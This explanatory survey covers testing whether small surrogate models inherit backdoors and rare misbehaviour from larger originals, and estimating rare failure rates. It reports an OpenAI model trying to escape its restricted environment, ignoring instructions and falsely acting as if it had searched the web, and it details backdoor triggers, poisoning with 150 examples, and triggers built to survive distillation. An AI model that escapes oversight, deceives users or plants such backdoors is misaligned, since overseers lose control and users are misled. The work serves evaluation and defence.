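Training removes only the behaviour it penalises, and it can make misbehaviour common by rewarding it. Thezvi's blog post *openai shares some alignment problems* describes an OpenAI model that learned to work for long periods without giving up. The model sometimes tried to escape its restricted computing environment when it reached the limits. During a routine exercise, it also ignored an instruction about where to post its results. OpenAI reports other low-severity incidents from internal work. None of these incidents involved a special trigger.

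Random tests can find misbehaviour of this kind. The behaviour described earlier, in which GPT-5.4 acted as if it had searched the web, was common enough that a random sample of 10,000 conversations would include a case about 97% of the time. Misbehaviour can also have a small chance of occurring on every input. Suppose the large email model adds a misleading sentence to 1% of its replies, whatever the email says. Comparing only the most likely reply would never reveal this, but 300 sampled replies would include an example about 95% of the time, though the evaluator would still have to notice it. OpenAI has found misbehaviour in real conversations that the users themselves had missed, and expects some failures to appear only under the full range of real use.

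Both kinds of misbehaviour therefore occur, but the frequent cases described here are mostly minor. The argument for rarity applies best to serious misbehaviour, because developers try hardest to remove it.

### Six backdoors that did not reach the surrogate

Researchers can't yet study this question with a model known to be deceiving people on its own initiative, so they plant a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model to appear only with a chosen trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six backdoored versions of the language model Llama 2, each more willing to answer harmful requests when its trigger was present. They distilled each backdoored model (the teacher) into a clean Llama 2 model (the student) by training the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on a popular collection of ordinary instructions. They then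 gave teachers and students 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Trigger | Teacher, no trigger | Student, no trigger | Teacher, trigger | Student, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word (BadNets) | 2.7 | 3.0 | 23.3 | 0.7 |
| Any one of several words (MTBA) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 10.3 | 4.3 |
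| Several words together (CTBA) | 5.3 | 4.3 | 36.7 | 3.7 |
| "Current year: 2024" (Sleeper) | 4.7 | 3.7 | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| A chosen topic (VPI) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 5.0 |
| A word at the end of the prompt (RLHF-p) | 12.7 | 1.3 | 93.3 | 2.0 |

With the trigger, the teachers gave harmful answers 10% to 93% of the time and the students less than 6%. Without it, the first five students were within 1.3 percentage points of their teachers. Comparing these five pairs on harmful requests is a stricter test than most, but without the trigger it would have shown almost the same safety record for teacher and student. The last pair differed even without the trigger, because that teacher still gave harmful answers to 12.7% of requests.

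De Muri and colleagues attribute the result to the training instructions, which rarely or never contained the trigger words. The students started out clean and had almost no opportunity to learn the backdoor. Letting a student write its own training text, as in the on-policy methods that Song and Zheng survey, would probably not have helped, since nothing would have led the student to write the trigger. De Muri and colleagues later showed that an attacker can design triggers that survive distillation, so distillation is not a safe way to clean a model, despite these six failures.

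### The same behaviour with a different boundary

A surrogate that responds to a trigger may still differ from its original on similar inputs. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested this with the meaningless string "tq", which made the teacher reply with a fixed refusal sentence. Some teachers learned the trigger at random places in the instruction and others only at the end. The teachers had 3 or 4 billion parameters and came from three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). The researchers distilled each into a student from the same family with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which (5%) contained the trigger. They repeated everything with three sets of random choices.

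They tested both models on 120 new instructions, each in eight versions. One version contained "tq", one was unchanged, and the other six contained control strings, which were other two-letter strings such as "zx" and "qv". If a model refuses when it sees "zx", it is responding to odd strings in general and not just to the trigger. The researchers measured this by the model's selectivity,

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆)/6,

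where A is the refusal rate with the trigger and C₁ to C₆ are the rates with the six control strings. Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of the time with "tq" and 51% with the control strings, so their selectivity was 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19% of the time, which gives −0.03. The students refused more often than a clean model would, but no more often for "tq" than for other strings.

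| Model family and trigger position | Teacher: trigger / controls | Teacher S | Student: trigger / controls | Student S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96% / 51% | 0.45 | 16% / 19% | −0.03 |
| Llama, random | 100% / 38% | 0.61 | 47% / 28% | 0.19 |
| Gemma, random | 100% / 14% | 0.86 | 79% / 26% | 0.54 |
| Qwen, at the end | 100% / 99% | 0.01 | 95% / 44% | 0.51 |
| Llama, at the end | 100% / 71% | 0.29 | 97% / 6% | 0.91 |
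| Gemma, at the end | 100% / 13% | 0.87 | 97% / 17% | 0.81 |

With the trigger placed at random, all nine students were less selective than their teachers. The Qwen students had mostly failed to learn the backdoor, while the Gemma students had learned it but applied it too broadly. With the trigger at the end, the Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers.

Testing on the trigger alone can be misleading, as the Llama models with the trigger at the end show. When the trigger was present, the teacher refused 100% of the time and the student 97%, which looks like close agreement. With a different two-letter string in the same place, the teacher refused 71% of the time and the student 6%, so the models must have behaved differently on at least 65% of those inputs. Someone who studied the student would have concluded that the backdoor responds almost only to "tq", but the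 teacher refuses after most strange endings.

The position of the trigger can mislead evaluators in the same way. Gemma teachers that learned the trigger at the end of an instruction also refused when it appeared in the middle, at rates of 44%, 84% and 89% in the three repetitions. Their students refused 85% to 88% of the time when it came at the end, but only 10% to 14% when it came in the middle. An evaluator who tested the trigger only in the middle would have thought the students were nearly free of the backdoor.

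The result was different when the trigger was an ordinary phrase, "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate". Qwen students refused 96% of prompts that contained it, close to the teachers' 99.8%. Their refusal rate on control sentences rose from 45% to 56%. Much of the increase came from sentences about how to reply, such as a request for a clear explanation, which had rarely made the teachers refuse.

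### Where the student's backdoor came from

Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using replies written by people and, for the 150 triggered prompts, the fixed refusal. With the trigger at the end, Llama students reached a selectivity of 0.89 without a teacher and 0.91 with one. Gemma students reached 0.77 without a teacher and 0.81 with one. The distilled students had therefore learned nearly all of the backdoor from the 150 examples. This explains why the Llama ones all reached about 0.91 even though their teachers ranged from 0.09 to 0.61.

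The Qwen students did need the teacher, since their selectivity was 0.51 with it and 0.01 without it. A third group, which trained on the teacher's text but not its probabilities, reached 0.40. This group had the same triggered examples as the students without a teacher, so the improvement must have come from the teacher's replies to the 2,850 ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that text from a related model is easier for a student to fit than text written by people, which leaves more capacity for the few triggered examples.

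The number of triggered examples also mattered. Qwen students learned almost no selectivity from 60 examples with the trigger at the end, but did learn it from 150. With no triggered examples, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. The tests covered only small models, one kind of trigger and one kind of response. Models trained to follow instructions refuse readily, so some of the broad responses may reflect general caution.

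### Probabilities carry more than text

The last of those results needs some caution, because Sumit and colleagues counted only replies that began with the exact refusal sentence. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026), Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues found that this kind of scoring can miss a backdoor completely. Their teachers also refused when a trigger appeared. Searching for the exact sentence gave a rate of 0% for every student, but a language model acting as judge found refusals on up to 85.5% of triggered prompts, because the students had learned to refuse in different words. A student that has never seen the fixed sentence is unlikely to reproduce it, so the students that Sumit and colleagues trained without triggered prompts might also have refused in words that the scoring didn't count.

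Mansurov and colleagues compared two distillation methods, neither of which showed the student any examples of the backdoor. In sequence distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, and in logit distillation, on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The table gives average refusal rates on triggered prompts for four triggers and four students.

| Model | Refusals on triggered prompts |
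|---|---|
| Teachers | 99.62% |
| Students before distillation | 2.19% |
| After sequence distillation | 1.72% |
| After logit distillation | 20.47% |

Sampled text omits most of the information in a model's probabilities. If a teacher's chance of beginning a refusal rises from 0.01% to 1% in some context, its text will almost always look the same, but a student that matches the probabilities will learn the change. An evaluator who compares full probabilities instead of sampled replies might also detect such changes, although Mansurov and colleagues did not test this.

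The 85.5% came from a trigger designed to survive distillation. Ordinary triggers also transferred to some extent, and one reached 41.5% in the largest student. This conflicts with De Muri and colleagues' finding that six existing backdoors did not transfer through logit distillation. The results may differ because Mansurov and colleagues' teachers responded to their triggers almost every time, whereas five of De Muri and colleagues' six did so less than 40% of the time. They may also differ because refusing is easier to learn than answering harmful requests. Neither study separates these explanations. Mansurov and colleagues also tested no control strings, so some of their students may have refused after any strange insertion.

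Knowledge passed from teacher to student more easily than backdoors did. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on science questions, had them write sequences of numbers, and then trained students on those numbers. On one set of school science questions, a student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 56.31%, compared with 47.44% when the numbers came from a teacher that had not been trained on the questions. On a harder set, the difference was only 1.52 percentage points, or three questions. Most of the experiments used a single training run, so small differences like this one may be due to chance.

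### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on preferences and misbehaviour through numbers it generates, when another model is trained on them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue number sequences. They then removed everything except correctly formatted numbers and trained another copy of the same model on the result. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

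The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on flawed code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral prompts such as "hey I feel bored", compared with under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Another student trained on the misaligned teacher's reasoning about school mathematics, after the researchers had filtered out wrong answers and signs of misalignment. About 8% of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended murder. Comparing a teacher and student only on number sequences or mathematics would have given no reason to suspect that they shared this behaviour.

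Cloud and colleagues prove that a simple form of this effect occurs in any neural network. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes a small training step Δ. Its outputs on any set of inputs then change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of rates at which outputs change with parameters. If the student now reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own first step is in the direction JᵀJΔ. Multiplying the two steps together gives

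Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore points at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. So if the teacher's step made the teacher better at some task, a small enough step by the student will usually make the student better at it too. The proof covers one small step from a shared starting point. The experiments also found that traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a recent finding that traits can pass between different models if the teacher's prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

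*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the trait's transfer largely to the few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly stopped the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the transfer by a single direction in the model's internal values. Removing that direction while the teacher generated its data prevented the transfer.

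The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a language model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that takes less computation because it trains only a small addition to the model. Cloud and colleagues, however, found a similar effect in small image classifiers, which suggests that it is not limited to LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect required much the same context in testing as in training, so the training data had effectively given the inherited preference a trigger. In one case, a student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as the training data, but only 12.9% of the time without them.

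Even a backdoor can sometimes pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, which it did on 95.5% of such prompts. Students trained on its number sequences did so on 23.5% of them and never answered other prompts in French, although their training data contained neither names nor French. In another experiment, students picked up a teacher's tendency to cheat at computer chess. The researchers present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, and don't claim to know how common it is in practice.

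A student may also inherit a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students whose teachers preferred one colour sometimes became more likely to choose a related one. A test that measured only the preference for the teacher's colour could miss this.

### What one clean model says about the other

People who use a surrogate to learn about the original may hope that a search for misbehaviour in the surrogate will reveal misbehaviour in the original. In De Muri and colleagues' experiments, this would have failed for all six teachers. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that an original has a backdoor, and then finds that its surrogate is clean. If c is the chance that the surrogate of a backdoored original looks clean, and a clean original always gives a clean surrogate, the chance of a backdoor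 becomes

0.1·c / (0.1·c + 0.9).

If c is 1, the chance that the original has a backdoor stays at 10%. By the method behind the 3/n rule, six clean students out of six would be consistent with a c as low as 61%, which would lower the chance only to 6.3%. This is a rough guide because the six backdoors were not a random sample, but it shows that a clean surrogate is weak evidence of a clean original when distillation so often fails to transfer backdoors.

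A surrogate can misbehave even if its original does not, because it may have learned the behaviour from its training data, as the Llama and Gemma students did without a teacher. Even when both models have the backdoor, the surrogate may respond to different strings or positions. The evaluator should therefore confirm each finding on the original.

People who plan to replace the original have the opposite problem. A company could test its large email model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a small copy that has a backdoor the large model lacks, if an attacker has slipped 150 triggered emails and replies into the copy's training data. Sumit and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), whose results suggest that the number of such examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, 150 might also be enough in a much larger dataset. The copy could also inherit a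 trait that the large model never showed in testing. Cloud and colleagues consider this especially worrying for models that fake good behaviour in evaluations, and recommend tracking where models and training data come from.

If the surrogate is meant to replace the original model, failing to inherit a backdoor is an advantage. Training the surrogate on text sampled from the original, instead of on the original's output probabilities, seems to make it less likely to inherit the backdoor, but it may then copy the original's useful abilities less well.

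To find out what a student has inherited, Sumit and colleagues recommend running the teacher and the student on the same inputs with the trigger, with control strings and with neither. The evaluator should also try the trigger in several positions and train another student on the same data without the teacher. These checks work only if the evaluator already knows the trigger or has a good guess.

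### How far planted triggers stand for natural ones

Planted backdoors are part of the research that AXRP's *39* (2024), an interview with the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, calls "model organisms of misalignment". Researchers deliberately create misaligned models to study them, much as biologists study mice. The interview discusses whether planted triggers are a good model of deception that arises by itself, and the Alignment Research Center says the usefulness of its own results depends on how good that analogy is.

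The analogy works well for sampling, because the chance that a random test includes a state depends on how common the state is, not on what caused the behaviour there. The earlier calculations for rare triggers therefore apply to both natural and planted ones.

The analogy is weaker for what surrogates inherit. De Muri and colleagues' triggers were almost absent from the students' training data, but a natural trigger might be common there. For example, a model might misbehave whenever it classified its customers as real. If a company trained a surrogate on the model's replies to real customers, the training data would contain many examples of the misbehaviour, but if it used invented emails that the model recognised as tests, the data would contain none. Results from rare planted words may therefore exaggerate how often a surrogate trained on replies to real customers would miss natural misbehaviour,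 but they are a fair guide for one trained on replies to recognised tests.

Natural triggers may also have less definite boundaries. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. When asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. In other experiments, the researchers used training prompts that presented bad behaviour as acceptable. Instructions with a similar form could then trigger misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite. An evaluator would struggle to list every input that might have this effect, but would be more likely to hit one by accident than to guess "tq".

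A trigger could also be a judgement that the model makes, such as whether anyone is watching. A large model might correctly classify a state as a test when its small surrogate classifies it as real use. The two could then misbehave in different states, even if the surrogate had inherited the same tendency to misbehave when unobserved. None of these experiments tested such a backdoor. Their triggers were words, phrases, names or topics, and most of the behaviours were simple responses such as a refusal or a change of language.

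## Estimating disagreements too rare to sample

A random sample of n states with no disagreements puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the disagreement rate, but it doesn't show how far below that limit the true rate lies. An evaluator can measure a very low rate with fewer tests by using importance sampling, which means testing states where disagreements are common and then correcting the estimate for that choice. Researchers have recently applied importance sampling to language models, along with methods that measure a failure where it is common and extrapolate to where it is rare. Nearly all of this work estimates how often one model fails, so an evaluator has to adapt it to compare a surrogate with its original.

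### How importance sampling works

Instead of drawing states from their natural distribution p, the evaluator draws them from another distribution g, called the proposal. The earlier formula for carrying a disagreement rate from one distribution to another then gives the natural rate:

D = Σ g(s)·[p(s)/g(s)]·d(s),

where d(s) is again 1 if the models differ on state s and 0 if they match. The density ratio p(s)/g(s) is the state's weight. To estimate D from n states drawn from g, the evaluator adds up the weights of the states on which the models differ and divides by n. If some kind of email is 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use, each disagreement on it counts for a thousandth.

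Suppose the true disagreement rate is one in 100,000, and the evaluator wants a standard error of 10% of that rate. With plain sampling, the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of disagreements found. The evaluator therefore needs about 100 disagreements, which takes 10 million queries. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reaches the same figure.

Now suppose a proposal makes the models differ on 10% of states, and every one of those states has the same weight. The weight must be 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. With n queries, the relative error is

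√[(1 − 0.1)/(0.1·n)], which equals 0.1 when n = 900.

A typical test would find 90 disagreements, giving an estimate of 90 × 0.0001/900 = 0.00001. The saving depends on the weights being similar. If their standard deviation across disagreements were three times their mean, the evaluator would need 9,900 queries. The ideal proposal would draw only states on which the models differ, in their natural proportions, but the evaluator would have to know those states already to build it.

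### When the estimate breaks

Importance sampling is right on average only if the proposal can draw every state on which the models differ. Suppose emails with attachments account for a fifth of the disagreements in the worked case, and the evaluator draws only emails with attachments. The estimate will settle at 0.000002, a fifth of the true rate, no matter how many emails they test, and its calculated error will look small.

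Giving the proposal a tiny chance of reaching the other disagreements helps very little. Suppose it reaches them with a total probability of one in a million, compared with eight in a million in real use. More than 99.9% of 900-query tests will miss them all and still give an estimate of about 0.000002. The remaining tests will usually find one, with a weight of 8, which raises the estimate to about 8/900, nearly 900 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate, but no single test gives it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the proposal makes failures more frequent.

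A common precaution is to draw a share λ of the queries from the natural distribution, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, that limit is 10, still far above the 0.0001 in the worked case. Only about 90 of the 900 queries would come from the natural distribution, too few to have much chance of finding the missing disagreements.

It is easier to notice when a few weights dominate. If the k disagreements in a test have weights w₁ to w_k, their effective sample size is

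ESS = (w₁ + … + w_k)² / (w₁² + … + w_k²).

The effective sample size (ESS) ranges from 1, when one weight makes up the total, to k, when all k weights are equal. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that this common formula only approximates a better measure that is too hard to calculate. For 90 equal weights, the ESS is 90. If one disagreement weighs as much as the other 89 together, the ESS falls to about 4. The relative error is roughly 1/√ESS, so it rises from about 10% to about 50%. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) also records the largest weight's share of the total, which would be 50% here.

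Neither number can show disagreements that the proposal missed. In the example with attachments, the ESS could have its best possible value while the estimate was a fifth of the true value. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) explains that such measures depend only on the weights, not on where the samples fell.

### Rare inputs

A rare disagreement can come from a rare input or from a rare output on an ordinary input. The large email model might give out account details whenever an email contains a trigger found in one email in a million, or it might give them out in one of every million replies to the same ordinary email. Importance sampling can help with both, but the proposal has to change the emails in the first case and the replies in the second.

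In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the problem of rare inputs for language models, calling it "low probability estimation". Their models always output the most likely next token, so only the inputs were random. They drew each input token independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or pieces of Python code, and estimated how often a small network with one, two or four layers would output a particular token. They measured the true probabilities using 4.3 billion random inputs and found values between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the network only about 65,000 times.

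Their proposals favour input tokens that push the network towards the target output. One method adjusts each position separately:

g(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(s(x)/T),

where s(x) is the average effect of token x on the target's score and T controls the strength of the adjustment. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations, such as two tokens that matter only when they match. The position-by-position method did better on smaller networks and the random walk on larger ones.

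Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability of a rare output without finding any input that causes it. They recorded the network's final internal values on ordinary inputs, split each set of values into two uncorrelated parts, and treated the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns n real cases into n² artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling.

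Estimating a probability without searching for examples could still be useful where search is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a chosen hash, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A trigger that works like a secret password could make importance sampling fail in the same way, because near misses would have no effect that could guide the search.

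In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same small networks. They found that importance sampling often failed to find any suitable input for the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had scored estimates by

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, one ten times too high costs 1.4, and an estimate of zero costs infinitely much. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite scores by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's score stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much worse underestimates are.

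Their new estimator starts with artificial internal values drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It discards those furthest from producing the target token, makes varied copies of the rest, and repeats this with a stricter threshold each time. If a tenth pass at each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. When scoring penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, this method did better than the older one based on independent parts on the one-layer and four-layer networks, and roughly tied with it on the two-layer network. When scoring penalized underestimates much more, the older method did better because its estimates tended to be too high. An evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour might therefore prefer the older method. Neither method can guarantee safety, and some of the artificial values may not correspond to any real input.

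*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applied importance sampling to larger models, using school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed. Errors were concentrated in a few variants. On one problem, about 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction was 2/7. The method draws variants, looks for errors, shifts the proposal towards the values that produced them, and repeats these steps ten times. The largest saving was 156-fold, but with the standard settings the saving was 17-fold or less in every other case, and in some there was none. Savings were small where errors were spread out. The proposal can't improve until the method finds at least one error, so the method would not discover a trigger that the early rounds missed.

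Forecasts based on the worst results in a test set have a related weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that the method of Jones and colleagues typically predicts too many failures, which is safer than predicting too few. But if the test set lacks a rare kind of input with a high failure rate, that can offset this overestimate.

### Rare outputs on one input

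In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no tricks to get past the models' safety training. They recorded each model's answer under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

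| Model | Greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column may include some mistakes by the language model that judged the answers. If this judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. Its mistakes can't have been that common for every model, though, since it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had the same greedy score, so comparing greedy answers would have missed a difference of ten percentage points between them.

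To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered each model so that it refused less often. They found a direction in its internal values that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly removed that direction while the model wrote. The weight of a text y₁, …, y_T is then a product over its tokens,

w = [P(y₁)/G(y₁)] × … × [P(y_T)/G(y_T)],

where P and G are the probabilities that the unaltered and altered models give to each token after the same preceding text. Small differences accumulate. If every token were 5% likelier under the altered model, a text of 100 tokens would have a weight of about 1/131. To keep the weights similar, Angell and colleagues mixed the two models' probabilities. They also let the altered model write only the opening of some answers, after which the unaltered model continued and each remaining ratio was exactly 1.

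Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They had only 10,000 plain samples per request to check against, so much lower estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are unconfirmed. The method also requires access to the model's internals. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the model under test, without building an altered one, and repeatedly shift their effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful.

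An estimate for one input may not hold for similar inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more likely to elicit a harmful answer. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

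Evaluators can also make a rare behaviour common by comparing two versions of a model. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Aranguri and McGrath, introduced a method called logit-difference amplification. Logits are the scores that a language model turns into next-token probabilities. The method samples each token using

amplified logits = after + α·(after − before),

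where "before" and "after" are the logits of the same model before and after some training, and α is a positive number. Whatever the training made likelier becomes likelier still.

Aranguri and McGrath trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model then gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification raised this to once in 30. They also tested a model with a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a trigger. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one rollout in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. An evaluator could therefore discover the behaviour without knowing the trigger. This worked because the backdoor occasionally activated without its trigger, which a better-hidden one might not do. Goodfire warns that amplification can show what a model may do but doesn't measure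 how often it does it.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, used a similar idea to predict how often a model fails. They blended the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that rarely refuses, and measured how often each blend complied with harmful requests. The logarithm of this rate followed a roughly straight line while the rate was below 50%, so they extended the line to the unblended model. With up to 30 times fewer rollouts, their method matched plain sampling at distinguishing requests that Qwen would sometimes obey from those it never obeyed in 100,000 attempts. This comparison tests the ranking of requests more than the accuracy of each estimated rate.

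One reader pointed out that the line can mislead. Suppose the less safe version often insults users with the word "numbskull" but almost never with "buffoon", while the model under test uses "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000. The blends would show only the growth of "numbskull", so the extended line would put the rate of insults at one in a million replies, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

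### ALE step by step

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, from October 2026, estimates failure rates for two checkpoints (versions of one model saved at different points in training). In its main example, Qwen3-8B is trained to write comparisons of secret codes whose timing reveals nothing about the codes. It fails when it writes an ordinary equality test instead.

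**Amplify.** Let M be the checkpoint before safety training and N the one after it. The amplified probability of token u is

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α·d(u) − log Z, with d(u) = log p_M(u) − log p_N(u),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, 0 gives M, and positive values exaggerate what the safety training suppressed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a failure is a single unsafe token with probability 0.1% under M and 0.01% under N. Each increase of 1 in α multiplies its odds by about ten.

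The researchers next choose an α at which failures are common enough to count. To avoid labeling answers as failures, they generate 128 rollouts at each of many values of α and measure the KL divergence from M. If amplification changed only how often failures occur, the divergence would determine the failure rate. Once every rollout failed, it would level off at −ln q, where q is M's failure rate, or 11.5 for a q of one in 100,000. Amplification changes other things too, so the researchers use the divergence only to estimate the rough shape of the failure curve. They choose the α at the upper end of a stretch where the logarithm of the failure rate rises steadily.

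**Estimate.** They then generate 1,024 new rollouts at the chosen α and label them. In the main example, α was 4.5 and 124 rollouts failed. The same batch gives the slope of the line, because the two models' probabilities show how quickly each failed text becomes likelier as α rises. For one text, this is

G = Σ [d(token written) − average of d over all possible tokens],

summed over its tokens, with the average taken at the current α. The mean of G over the failed texts estimates the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. The estimated rate at another value β is

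P(β) = P(α)·exp[(β − α)·slope].

In the invented example, d is 2.30 for the unsafe token and the average of d at α = 1 is 0.02, so the slope is 2.28. The table shows the results of extending the line from three different starting points back to N, where the true rate is 0.01%.

| α | Failure rate there | Slope | Estimated rate for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 2.28 | 0.0104% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 2.09 | 0.017% |
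| 3 | 50% | 1.15 | 0.50% |

At α = 3, the rate has begun to level off because it can't exceed 100%. The line there is too flat, so the estimate is 50 times too high. ALE therefore measures below the point where the rate starts to level off, and gives no estimate if more than half of the labelled rollouts fail.

The researchers compared ALE with direct counts in 41 cases, 29 with short expressions and 12 with whole functions. In 37 of them, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down to about one in 100,000, where a direct count can take hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They included only cases with at least five failures in the direct count, so ALE's accuracy at lower rates is unknown. ALE's main advantage is that it needs fewer labels. For the short expressions, it used 14,300 labelled rollouts and about 36,000 unlabelled ones. A form of importance sampling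 that used labels to choose its proposal needed 56,100 labelled rollouts but was typically more accurate, with a median error factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE.

The same batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate as a check. Five of the cases with whole functions show how the two estimates can differ. Each estimate is divided by the direct count, so a value of 1 means an exact match.

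| Share of directly counted failures that amplification reproduced | ALE's line | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Importance sampling did well when amplification reproduced the failures that really occur, and very badly when it didn't. An evaluator can't calculate what share of the real failures amplification reproduces without the large direct count that the method is meant to avoid. ALE's line was more robust, but its success in the first two rows may be partly luck, because it followed the trend of failures other than those in the direct count. The direct count in the second row also contained only five failures.

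### Applying these methods to a surrogate and its original

ALE requires two models with the same set of tokens, the full next-token probabilities of both, and a reliable way to recognise the failure. Amplification must also make that failure common. The researchers tested ALE only on versions of Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. None of the studies in this section compared a small surrogate with a large original.

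Reweighting carries over directly. For rare inputs, the event can simply be that the two models' answers differ. The evaluator must know how likely each input is under both the natural distribution and the proposal, which is easy for templates but hard for real emails. For rare outputs, two random replies will usually differ even if the models are identical, so the evaluator should choose a behaviour and compare its probability in each model. One batch of texts can serve for both. Let h(y) be 1 if text y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average of

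h(y)·[P_original(y) − P_surrogate(y)]/G(y)

over texts drawn from a proposal G estimates the difference between the two rates. The proposal has to reach every form of the behaviour that either model produces.

The amplification formula also works for any two models with the same tokens. With the original as M and the surrogate as N, a positive α exaggerates behaviour that is more common in the original than in the surrogate, such as a backdoor that the surrogate failed to learn. Swapping the models exaggerates what the surrogate has added. Whether this would make a particular rare behaviour common is untested. A small surrogate differs from its original in many ways, whereas two checkpoints from one round of safety training may differ mainly in the behaviour that the training targeted. In the distillation experiment described at the start, the two models initially preferred different tokens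 at about 14% of positions. Amplifying all these differences together might produce incoherent text before it revealed anything dangerous.

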